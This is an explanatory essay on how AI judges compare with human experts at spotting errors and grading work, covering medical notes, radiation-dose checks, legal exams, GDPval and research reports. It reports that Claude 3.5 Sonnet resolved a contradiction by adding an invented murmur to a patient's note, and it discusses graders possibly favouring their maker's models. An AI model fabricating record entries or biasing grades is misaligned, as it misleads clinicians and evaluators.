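Most of the texts (3,360) come from multiple-choice questions in medical board exams. Annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals, and medical students planted errors in half of them. Each of those errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

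Two doctors reviewed 569 of the 925 notes in the test set, while the models reviewed all of them. Slightly more than half of the notes contained an error. The table shows results for the doctors and two of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates for each type of error. The doctors' figures in those columns are approximate because their sample may have contained a slightly different mix of notes.

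| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | about 71% | about 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model. It raised false alarms about as often as the first doctor but found fewer of the errors. OpenAI's o1-preview found more errors than either doctor, but it also flagged most of the correct notes, so its flags were weak evidence of an error. The two doctors' scores were eight points apart, and a typical doctor's score is hard to estimate from only two people.

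Reviewers sometimes recognized that a text contained an error but misidentified it. On the hospital notes, the first doctor was right 76% of the time about whether there was an error, but only 42% of the time about which sentence contained it, if any. So in about a third of these notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. The way the students planted the errors may explain this, since a reader who notices that two sentences contradict each other can easily blame the wrong one.

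### Two notes from the test

In one note, a 23-year-old man suddenly loses consciousness while pitching in a baseball game and recovers after resuscitation. His doctor finds an unusually strong wave in the pulse of a neck vein, a double beat over the tip of the heart, and an extra heart sound, but no murmur. The diagnosis in the note is aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

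The planted diagnosis, aortic stenosis, seems plausible because it can make people collapse during exertion and can thicken the heart muscle, which would account for the extra sound. But it typically causes a murmur as blood rushes through the narrow valve, and the doctor recorded that there was none. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle grows abnormally thick. Readers can easily skim past the evidence against aortic stenosis, which is one short sentence about the absent murmur.

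Both doctors and four OpenAI models made the right correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the conflict between the diagnosis and the missing murmur, but it kept the diagnosis and changed the note to report a murmur. It correctly explained where doctors usually hear the murmur of aortic stenosis. A clinician who accepted the model's correction would have added an invented finding to the patient's record.

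Another note describes a 50-year-old woman who is weak, tired and pale, with stomach pain, heartburn and a fast pulse. The planted error is the sentence "Fecal occult blood test is completed", which refers to a test for hidden blood in the stool. According to the answer key, the sentence should have said that the patient was referred for an endoscopy, a camera examination of the digestive tract. Ben Abacha and colleagues print reviewers' answers for this note, and none of them gives that correction. The second doctor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found no error. The first doctor thought an earlier cervical biopsy needed follow-up, and most of the OpenAI models objected to the woman's vitamin B12.

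It's doubtful that this sentence is an error. Candidates in the original exam had to choose the best next step and could compare endoscopy with the other options. The note doesn't list those options, so neither the doctors nor the models had the context to settle the matter. A stool test also doesn't rule out an endoscopy afterwards.

### The same model with better instructions

Four newer models given the original prompt all scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier 70.2% on this test. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) found in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* that GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 66.9% of the notes, Grok 4 on 67.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 65.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54.7%.

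Myles and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt automatically:

1. GPT-5 reviews a batch of training notes.
2. A second copy of GPT-5 reads the verdicts, along with the right answers and the corrected sentences, and rewrites the instructions.
3. The program tests the new instructions on a separate set of notes and keeps every version that does best on at least one of them.

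With the best instructions, GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the test notes, between the two doctors' scores. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.6% on the exam-based notes and from 57.6% to 72.9% on the hospital notes, although none of the training notes came from the hospitals. The doctors still did better on the hospital notes, at 76.0% and 77.2%.

The model did not change, so GPT-5 probably already had most of the medical knowledge it needed, but not enough information about what counted as an error in this test. Some of the gain may also come from medical advice that ended up in the instructions. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because GPT-5's instructions drew on 2,189 training notes with answers, and Ben Abacha and colleagues do not mention giving the doctors similar practice.

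### Telling a flawed note from its correct twin

Researchers often score such tests with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines detection rate and precision. If half the notes are flawed, a reviewer that flags all of them scores 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish flawed notes from correct ones.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. The model reviews each note separately and succeeds only if it flags the flawed note and passes the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, and 13 did worse than chance. Two of the four test sets come from a newer benchmark, *MedErrBench* (2026), which criticises MEDEC for covering only one language and too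 few types of error.

A model's success rate on pairs can't be higher than the share of correct notes it marks as correct. In the original MEDEC test, o1-preview marked only about 38% of the correct notes as correct. If each of those notes had a flawed twin, o1-preview could have succeeded on at most about 38% of the pairs, even though it found 95% of the errors.

When a model flagged both notes in a pair, it had usually cited the right sentence in the flawed one. For example, one note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the other *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model that cites this sentence in both notes has located the possible error but hasn't identified which organism fits the patient. Citing the right sentence is therefore weak evidence of medical understanding, since a sentence that names the diagnosis or the organism is an obvious place to look. The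 same model could also flag too many notes in one language and too few in another.

These models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Planted errors in radiation doses

Recent models do much better when there is a calculation to check. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested whether 12 models could find errors in the kind of calculations that medical physicists do before a patient receives radiation. In some items the model saw a colleague's full worksheet, and in others only the final result. Half of the calculations contained a planted error. Five models found at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations, whether or not they saw the worksheet. However, most of the planted errors were large.

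Another test focused on a smaller error. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so a physicist has to correct for the difference when a clinic calibrates the beam at one distance and treats the patient at another. If the clinic calibrates at 101.5 cm and treats at 100 cm, the correction factor is 1.015², or about 1.03. Leaving it out gives the patient about 3% too much radiation, and one of Nusrat's items contained an error of that size.

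Three strong models caught the missing correction in all 20 flawed worksheets, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of them. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, made the correction in 17 of 20 calculations of its own. Claude Opus 5.5 made it in all 20 of its own, but accepted six of 20 wrong results when it saw only the colleague's final number. So a model can apply a rule in its own work and still fail to notice when someone else has broken it. Together with GPT-5's improvement under better instructions, this suggests that lack of knowledge explains only part of what AI judges miss in medicine.

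Even a very good detection rate could leave a clinic with many false alarms, because real calculations are rarely wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 calculations contain an error, and an AI judge catches 96.7% of the errors but also flags 4% of the correct calculations. It will catch nearly all ten errors and wrongly flag about 40 calculations, so only about one alarm in five will be real. On a benchmark where half the calculations are wrong, 96% of the same judge's alarms would be real.

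Human checks also miss many errors. Nusrat cites incident data from one institution where the physicists' review before treatment missed most of the errors it could have detected.

### Grading answers to medical questions

AI judges also grade other models' answers to medical questions. Szymanski and colleagues ran an early test in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2024), comparing an AI judge with experts in dietetics and mental health. The judge preferred the same answer as the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If each answer was equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of only 0.36 and 0.28.

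Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, report higher agreement on a different task. Both work for Redpine, whose literature search service they were evaluating. Claude Opus 5 answered 179 biomedical questions, once with ordinary web search and once with Redpine's service as well. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer should make. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim.

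Three PhD-level biomedical specialists, not necessarily physicians, then judged a sample of the same answers without knowing which search tools had produced them. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the individual experts at an average kappa of 0.59, and a second AI judge, Jev, at 0.55. The experts agreed with each other at only 0.48. As Dorm and Vesterbacka acknowledge, this does not show that the AI judges were better than the experts, whose own verdicts were noisy.

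Agreement among the experts also varied greatly between fields. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two judges. Alpha was 0.75 for sepsis and 0.52 for cardiology, but only 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology. The immunology figure covers just 16 claims, so it could easily be far off. Each expert judged all 22 questions in the main sample, so they probably judged some answers outside their own field.

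Most disagreements were about whether an answer had stated a claim or not addressed it. One question was how frailty relates to stroke risk in patients with two particular heart conditions. One required claim was that frailer patients already had higher scores for ordinary stroke risks, which might explain part of the link. If an answer contained only a general warning that other factors could be involved, one expert might accept it as close enough and another might not. More knowledge of immunology or cardiology wouldn't necessarily settle such a disagreement, because it is about how to read the answer.

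Dorm and Vesterbacka decided before collecting any labels that they would call an AI judge adequate only if the experts' alpha on whether an answer stated a claim reached 0.80. It reached 0.53, so they did not call the judge adequate. By the AI judge's count, the share of required claims that were stated rose by ten points with Redpine's service. An estimate that corrects this count with the experts' labels puts the gain at 15.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to 33.0, which includes zero, so the company's claim that its service improves answers depends largely on the AI judge.

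The higher agreement in this evaluation is not good evidence that AI judges have improved since 2024, because looking for a particular claim is a much narrower task than choosing the better of two answers, which involves weighing many qualities at once.

Better models can also make this kind of grading harder to interpret. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested models on 30 medical benchmarks, using AI judges for the open-ended ones. They noticed that some newer judges can correct poor reference answers, which they describe as both a benefit and an issue. Overruling a wrong answer key improves the grade, but the scores alone don't show whether the judge followed the key or its own answer.

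### A legal exam marked by GPT-4o

The clearest gap between experts and an AI judge comes from law. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. To join it, candidates take an exam in which they have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, write judgments for the 2025 exam. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked them, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

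| Judgment by | Substance (of 90): committee / GPT-4o | Style (of 10): committee / GPT-4o | Total: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

A candidate needs 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee would have disqualified all three judgments, while GPT-4o gave each of them at least 85 points. The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed on the style of GPT-4.1's and Claude's judgments, but not of Bielik's, which the committee found too terse to understand. GPT-4o's totals were within five points of each other, while the committee's spanned 29 points.

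The biggest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The committee gave each of the three judgments 0, and GPT-4o gave each 28. GPT-4.1 relied on provisions already quoted in the exam case and on rulings that were irrelevant or didn't support its argument. It also confused the content of a bid with the documents supporting it, and so decided a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited articles that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

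Karp and colleagues report that the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. Both models were deciding the same case, so at least one of these criticisms, as reported, must be wrong. This can't explain a difference of 50 points or more, but it suggests that the expert marks may contain errors too. The paper also doesn't give individual examiners' marks, so readers can't tell how much the examiners disagreed.

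GPT-4.1's judgment looked so professional that even the examiners at first thought it was legally sound. They found its problems on a closer reading. GPT-4o's feedback was mostly superficial and missed many of the weaknesses the committee had identified.

GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, so missing context or ignorance of Polish law can't fully explain the result. It apparently failed to check the judgments against that analysis. The model's age is a more likely cause. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and in Ma and colleagues' tests on mathematical proofs, the newer o3 made good use of a reference solution and marking scheme. But competition proofs differ from legal judgments, and three judgments on a single case are too few to show how a current model would do. Testing a current model on the same three judgments would be an easy way to find out.

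## Comparing professional work of similar quality

The Polish examiners could mark each judgment against a correct legal analysis, but much professional work has no single correct answer. Two competent accountants may write different reports from the same figures, and whoever commissioned the work has to decide which is better. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI models with professionals on such work. It also provides some of the best evidence on how often professionals agree with each other, and with an AI judge, about which of two pieces of work is better.

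### Choosing between unlabelled files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF that explains how to book guest accommodation. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

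Experts graded the models' work on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of which was a professional's work. The grader then ranked them and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so testing one model required 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours or more of expert time.

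The best model in the original paper was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o's was 12.5%.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. If some experts marked down anything that looked like AI output, they could agree with each other without judging the work's quality.

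### How GDPval measures agreement

An expert's verdict H is 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The AI grader's verdict A uses the same scale. Their agreement on a comparison is

1 − |H − A|

so identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a definite preference scores 0.5. Agreement between two experts works the same way.

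Suppose two experts pick the model's deliverable and a third calls a tie. The first two agree fully, and each half agrees with the third, so the experts' average agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 67%. If the AI grader also picks the model's deliverable, its average agreement with the three experts is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 83%. If it picks the professional's, its average agreement is (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 17%.

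Averaged over all the models, the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with them 65.7%. Ties earn half credit, so a grader who calls every comparison a tie scores at least 50%, which makes both figures look better than they are. If one deliverable were always better, nobody called ties and everyone's mistakes were independent, these figures would mean that an expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time and the AI grader about 74%. Those assumptions are too simple for real work, but the estimates suggest that the gap between the experts and the AI grader may be larger than five points.

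The measure also doesn't correct for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues say that Cohen's kappa and similar statistics apply less directly to verdicts with three ordered values. But weighted versions of kappa are designed for ordered values, so the paper could have reported a corrected figure, which would have made the results easier to interpret.

### Less agreement about stronger models

The experts agreed most with each other and with the AI grader on work from weaker models, and less on work from stronger ones. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weaker models' work is easier to tell from a professional's and graders are less likely to prefer it. The paper shows the agreement values for each model only in a chart.

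The first reason fits the idea that two judges agree less as the difference in quality shrinks. The second is partly arithmetic. If two graders each favoured GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time but chose those cases at random, they would still agree about 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 0.78). At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, they would agree only about 52% of the time. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the graders are skilled.

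The overall figure of 70.8% therefore also depends on which models OpenAI tested. Adding another model as weak as GPT-4o would have raised it, and dropping GPT-4o would have lowered it. The figure is probably too high to use as the human ceiling for an AI judge of today's models, at least for comparisons between closely matched work.

The lower agreement about strong models suggests that many of the pairs were hard to separate. A win rate near 50% does not show this by itself, because a model could be clearly better than the professional on half the tasks and clearly worse on the other half. Experts would then agree almost every time.

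A follow-up on GPT-5 supports this. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad the model's deliverables were when they had lost to the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts said that the original grader was wrong and the model's work was better. In the remaining 48% or so, they rated the work usable but weaker than the professional's. These experts apparently knew the first verdict, which may have discouraged some from disagreeing.

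Some of this disagreement may come from different priorities rather than mistakes. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and following instructions. Two deliverables may differ a lot and still be nearly equal overall. Two experts can read both carefully and reach opposite verdicts if one cares most about correct calculations and the other cares most about whether the slides are ready for a client.

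The same pattern appeared before GDPval, in the 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta's family of chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues had three people rate each pair of responses and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a relative of the AC1 statistic for ordered ratings. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the two models had similar win rates, as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT did, and higher when one model clearly won, as a mid-sized Llama 2 model did against Falcon. AC2 corrects for chance only slightly when most verdicts go the same way, so one-sided results may also explain part of this difference. The raters were judging chat responses, which take far less specialist knowledge to judge than an engineering drawing or a legal memo.

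### The AI grader and its maker's models

OpenAI based the AI grader on GPT-5. A later version of the GDPval paper explains that the grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a list of criteria written by experts. A second expert from the occupation reviews the list, a model helps refine it, and an expert checks each revision. The paper does not mention giving the human graders such a list. Even with the list, the AI grader agrees with the human graders less often than they agree with each other.

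The grader came closest to matching the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies, and did worse on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that this is because models often favour their own responses. The smaller differences in quality between strong models' work and professionals' can't be the whole explanation. Experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's more often than they preferred GPT-5's, so closeness in quality alone should have given the grader at least as much trouble with Claude.

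Self-preference could explain the results, but there are other possible explanations, such as the grader missing the kind of fault that GPT-5 makes. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, it looked at images of its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. A grader built on the same model may also tend to read a file's text without looking closely at the page. It would then overrate GPT-5's work even if it did not prefer GPT-5's style.

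Another possible cause is the software. The grader works in a closed environment with a fixed set of programs, and OpenAI's models had the same programs when they made their files. Claude, Gemini and Grok made theirs through their own companies' apps. A file that displays well in the grader's environment can look wrong on an expert's computer, and this seems most likely with files from the OpenAI models. The grader also lacks some of the fonts the professionals used, so their work may look worse to it than to a person.

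Using another company's model as the grader should help if the problem is self-preference, but not if the problem is the software, because a different model in the same environment would make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by having several companies' models grade the same files in the same environment and comparing each model's grades with the experts' grades. The tests on mathematical proofs gave mixed evidence of self-preference, so it is not a safe assumption here.

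The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python code and handles recorded speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, so the grader's agreement on the full set would probably be lower. They still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

### Newer models and the GDPval-AA ranking

Models have since overtaken the professionals on this benchmark. Arora's *GDPVAL* (December 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% against professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster reports that several models now exceed 50% and that the best wins or ties about 74% of the time.

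The poster does not report a new measurement of expert agreement for these models, and none seems to have been published for models released in 2026. It is hard to guess what one would show, but agreement might rise again as models surpass the professionals, since experts could find clearly better work as easy to recognise as clearly worse work. Comparisons between two leading models would probably remain difficult. Those comparisons matter most to someone choosing a model, but the original design compares each model with a professional.

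Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, compares them with each other on the same 220 tasks. Its ranking, GDPval-AA, uses AI judges instead of professionals. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the first version had Gemini 3 Pro compare two models' responses to the same task and declare a win, loss or tie. The company then converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated D points higher than another should win this share of their comparisons:

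1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 was second with 1399. A 29-point lead means the judge should prefer GPT-5.2's work about 54% of the time, so the judge rated the two models nearly equal.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three leading models and set the professionals' work at about 1000 points, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, objected that the ranking relies on AI judges and that the human rating is unclear. The current version instead fixes the scale by setting the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

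Artificial Analysis has taken some precautions. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains that the comparisons are blind, and notes from a podcast interview with the company's George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith report that extensive tests of the Gemini judge showed no self-preference. But a judge that is impartial between companies can still value different things than a professional does. Using a panel of three models reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but not of preferences all three share.

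Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of the ranking. On the usual scale, this means the panel should prefer the newer model's work about 44% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have done less thorough work, or work that professionals would find just as useful but that looked less impressive to the judges. Expert comparisons of the two models' files could help settle this, although the experts might disagree on many of the pairs.

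Researchers also use the ranking to decide how to train models. In *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training on demonstrations of professional tasks raised a small model from 879 to 1565 points. On the usual scale, the trained model should win about 98% of comparisons with the original, so the improvement could be an illusion only if the judges were very poor. Other decisions depend on much smaller differences. Together, two techniques for improving the training tasks added 81 points, equivalent to winning about 61% of comparisons. A modest preference shared by the judges, such as for longer or more elaborate files, could account for much of a gain that size.

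### Scores for business-school cases

A more recent comparison of human and AI judges comes from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant division chief who does not fit its collaborative culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 100% against a list of narrow criteria drawn from the instructor's solution.

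To check these scores, three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote their own criteria and scored the answers before seeing the AI judge's work. On the ten answers that all three graded, two human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a human score and an AI score. The AI judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average.

The gap between 46.7% and 40% is only two pairs (14 versus 12), because three people grading ten answers produce 30 pairs of human scores and 30 pairs of human and AI scores. The low agreement among the human graders is more striking, since more than half of the human pairs differed by over ten points. On one answer, the human scores ranged from 0 to 100%. Some of this disagreement must come from each grader deciding separately what a good answer should contain.

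After seeing the AI judge's score and reasoning, the graders preferred its score to their own or considered the two equivalent in 74% of cases. The AI judge may have identified things they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have made its score more convincing. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Patel and colleagues also had three small models from different companies score every answer from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings on individual questions were identical only 35% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of this noise, as it did for the mathematical proofs. But it would not remove a slight leniency towards Claude that all three judges shared, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by only 1.2 points in the main results.

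## Comparing research reports of similar quality

GDPval's experts compared slides, spreadsheets and drawings, where a formatting fault can be visible at a glance. Research reports are mostly prose and citations, and two good reports on the same question can take an hour to tell apart. "Deep research" systems produce such reports by planning a search, reading many sources and writing several pages with citations. Developers usually check an AI judge of these reports by counting how often it prefers the same report as an expert. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Jena Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) examines how much this check can show about a judge.

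### Medals for three reports

The institute's benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, contains 200 real questions about computer science. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures and averages them:

- Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.
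- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Each ranking of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged every pair.

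The AI judge scored each report separately, and the researchers then compared the scores. They counted two reports as tied if their scores differed by less than a cut-off, which they chose so that the scores produced ties about as often as the experts called them.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs of reports, and the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched an expert's verdict on 51.6%. When the two experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. Other judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, matched an expert's verdict on between 51.5% and 57.1% of the pairs, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of model.

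### How ties change the figures

The experts chose among three possible verdicts and agreed 55.0% of the time. The researchers counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other did not. When they relaxed this rule, agreement rose to 82.9%.

The paper describes its relaxed rule as giving half credit when only one expert calls a tie, but half credit can't produce the published figure of 82.9%. The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Even if all the other pairs involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The published figure fits full credit, which would mean that only one expert called a tie on 27.9% of pairs and the experts chose opposite reports on 17.1%.

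With that breakdown, half credit would give about 69%, close to the 70.8% that GDPval reports under the same rule. So the two groups of experts may have agreed about equally often, even though their headline figures differ by 16 points. Kappa depends on how often the experts called ties, but it is roughly 0.3 for any plausible share of ties if both called them equally often and neither report in a pair was more likely to win.

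### Close and clearly different systems

The agreement rates depend as much on which systems are compared as on how ties are counted. In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues recalculated both rates for smaller groups of systems. The two best systems were versions of the institute's own ScholarQA, followed by OpenAI's deep research system, and Perplexity's came last.

| Systems compared | Two experts agreed | AI judge and expert agreed |
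|---|---|---|
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The judge's agreement with experts nearly doubles from the first row to the last. It would appear to be well below the human ceiling if tested only on the first two groups, and above it if tested only on the last two.

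Expert agreement was no lower for the best two or three systems than for all six. This may be because systems with similar average quality can produce very different reports on the same question. The experts could apparently still see some of those differences, while the judge did worse. But the figures for two systems are imprecise. If all six appeared equally often, any two of them were compared only about 40 times, and a percentage based on 40 pairs can easily be off by 14 points.

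The judge ranked Elicit second, while the experts ranked it fifth. The researchers had converted all the reports to one format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports less appealing than they were in their original format. Excluding Elicit raised the judge's agreement with the experts by seven points.

### Experts on the topic and experts near it

Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller rounds to test whether a judge agrees most with the people who know most about a topic. In the first, four of the five experts each chose five questions within or near their own field. In the second, all five wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well, then judged the reports that answered them. The researchers call these groups near-experts and deep experts, though they are mostly the same people.

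The judge's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%. The researchers conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment. This is plausible, since someone who works on a topic may notice a missing paper or an outdated claim that other computer scientists would miss.

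The evidence is weak, however. The percentages represent 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 24 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each ranking produces three related pairs. The questions also differed between the rounds, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit in the second. Dropping Elicit had raised the judge's agreement in the main experiment, so replacing it here may have hidden part of the effect.

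The experts in these rounds also rated each report on the benchmark's four measures. On citation recall, the judge's agreement fell from 63.3% with near-experts to 53.3% with deep experts, perhaps because people who know the literature expect more support for a claim. Agreement on answer recall and citation precision rose by less than two percentage points. It rose clearly only on answer relevance, from 43.3% to 54.7%. But the correlation between the judge's and the experts' relevance rankings fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23, so the higher agreement may partly reflect how the ties happened to be distributed.

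The researchers then showed experts 151 of their disagreements with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasoning where it had given any. Experts in both groups kept their original answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004).

The judge agreed with people more often when they answered the same narrow question. Its answer-recall score matched the near-experts' overall preference on 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%. In a separate check, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and their citations, and agreed with the judge 69% of the time about whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the judge had accepted the citations as full support and the researcher had not. A citation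 that supports only part of a claim is a typical subtle error, and comparing whole reports would rarely reveal that the judge had missed it.

### Human drafts near the bottom of the ranking

Unlike the study of six systems, which included no human writers, *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared literature reviews from nine AI systems with human drafts. The team recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts saw two anonymous drafts at a time and chose the better starting point for a researcher. They also compared the drafts' coverage, support for claims, structure and suggestions for research, and could call a tie or reject both drafts. In total, they made about 3,000 judgments.

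The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five questions. AI systems won 208 of the 904 decided matches against human drafts (23.0%). On overall utility, the human drafts had an Elo rating of 1669, compared with 1449 for GPT-5.2, the best AI system. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means experts should prefer a human draft to one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time.

An AI judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the human drafts. In a sample of 500 comparisons, it rated GPT-5.2 at 2490 and the human drafts at 310, which put them eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook the fluency typical of AI models for quality.

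However, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, apart from two swaps between neighbours. The published ratings give a rank correlation of 0.97 for the AI systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. The paper reports 0.467, perhaps because it used only the sampled comparisons for both rankings. A developer who tested this judge only on AI-written reviews would have seen that it ranked them almost as the experts did, but would not have learned how it treats human-written ones.

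Other judges did better. GPT-5.4's ranking had a correlation of 0.770 with the experts', and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.809. These figures don't rule out the problem, because a judge that moved the human drafts from first to sixth place and left everything else in order would still have a correlation of 0.82.

Zhao and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation to 0.976 by showing it expert verdicts on similar drafts, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts. Part of this apparently large improvement may come from the judge learning to recognise human drafts, which would raise the correlation even if the judge had become no better at comparing two AI-written drafts.

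The experts agreed with each other on overall utility 86.1% of the time, while the Qwen judge agreed with them 60.6% of the time. The experts' high agreement is unsurprising because the drafts differed so much in quality, with the weakest AI system rated only 400. The experts agreed less on structure (63.9%) and on claim support and research suggestions (55.6% each). The expert agreement figures are all multiples of 1/36, so they may be based on only a few dozen comparisons.

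### A judge that matched people more than they matched each other

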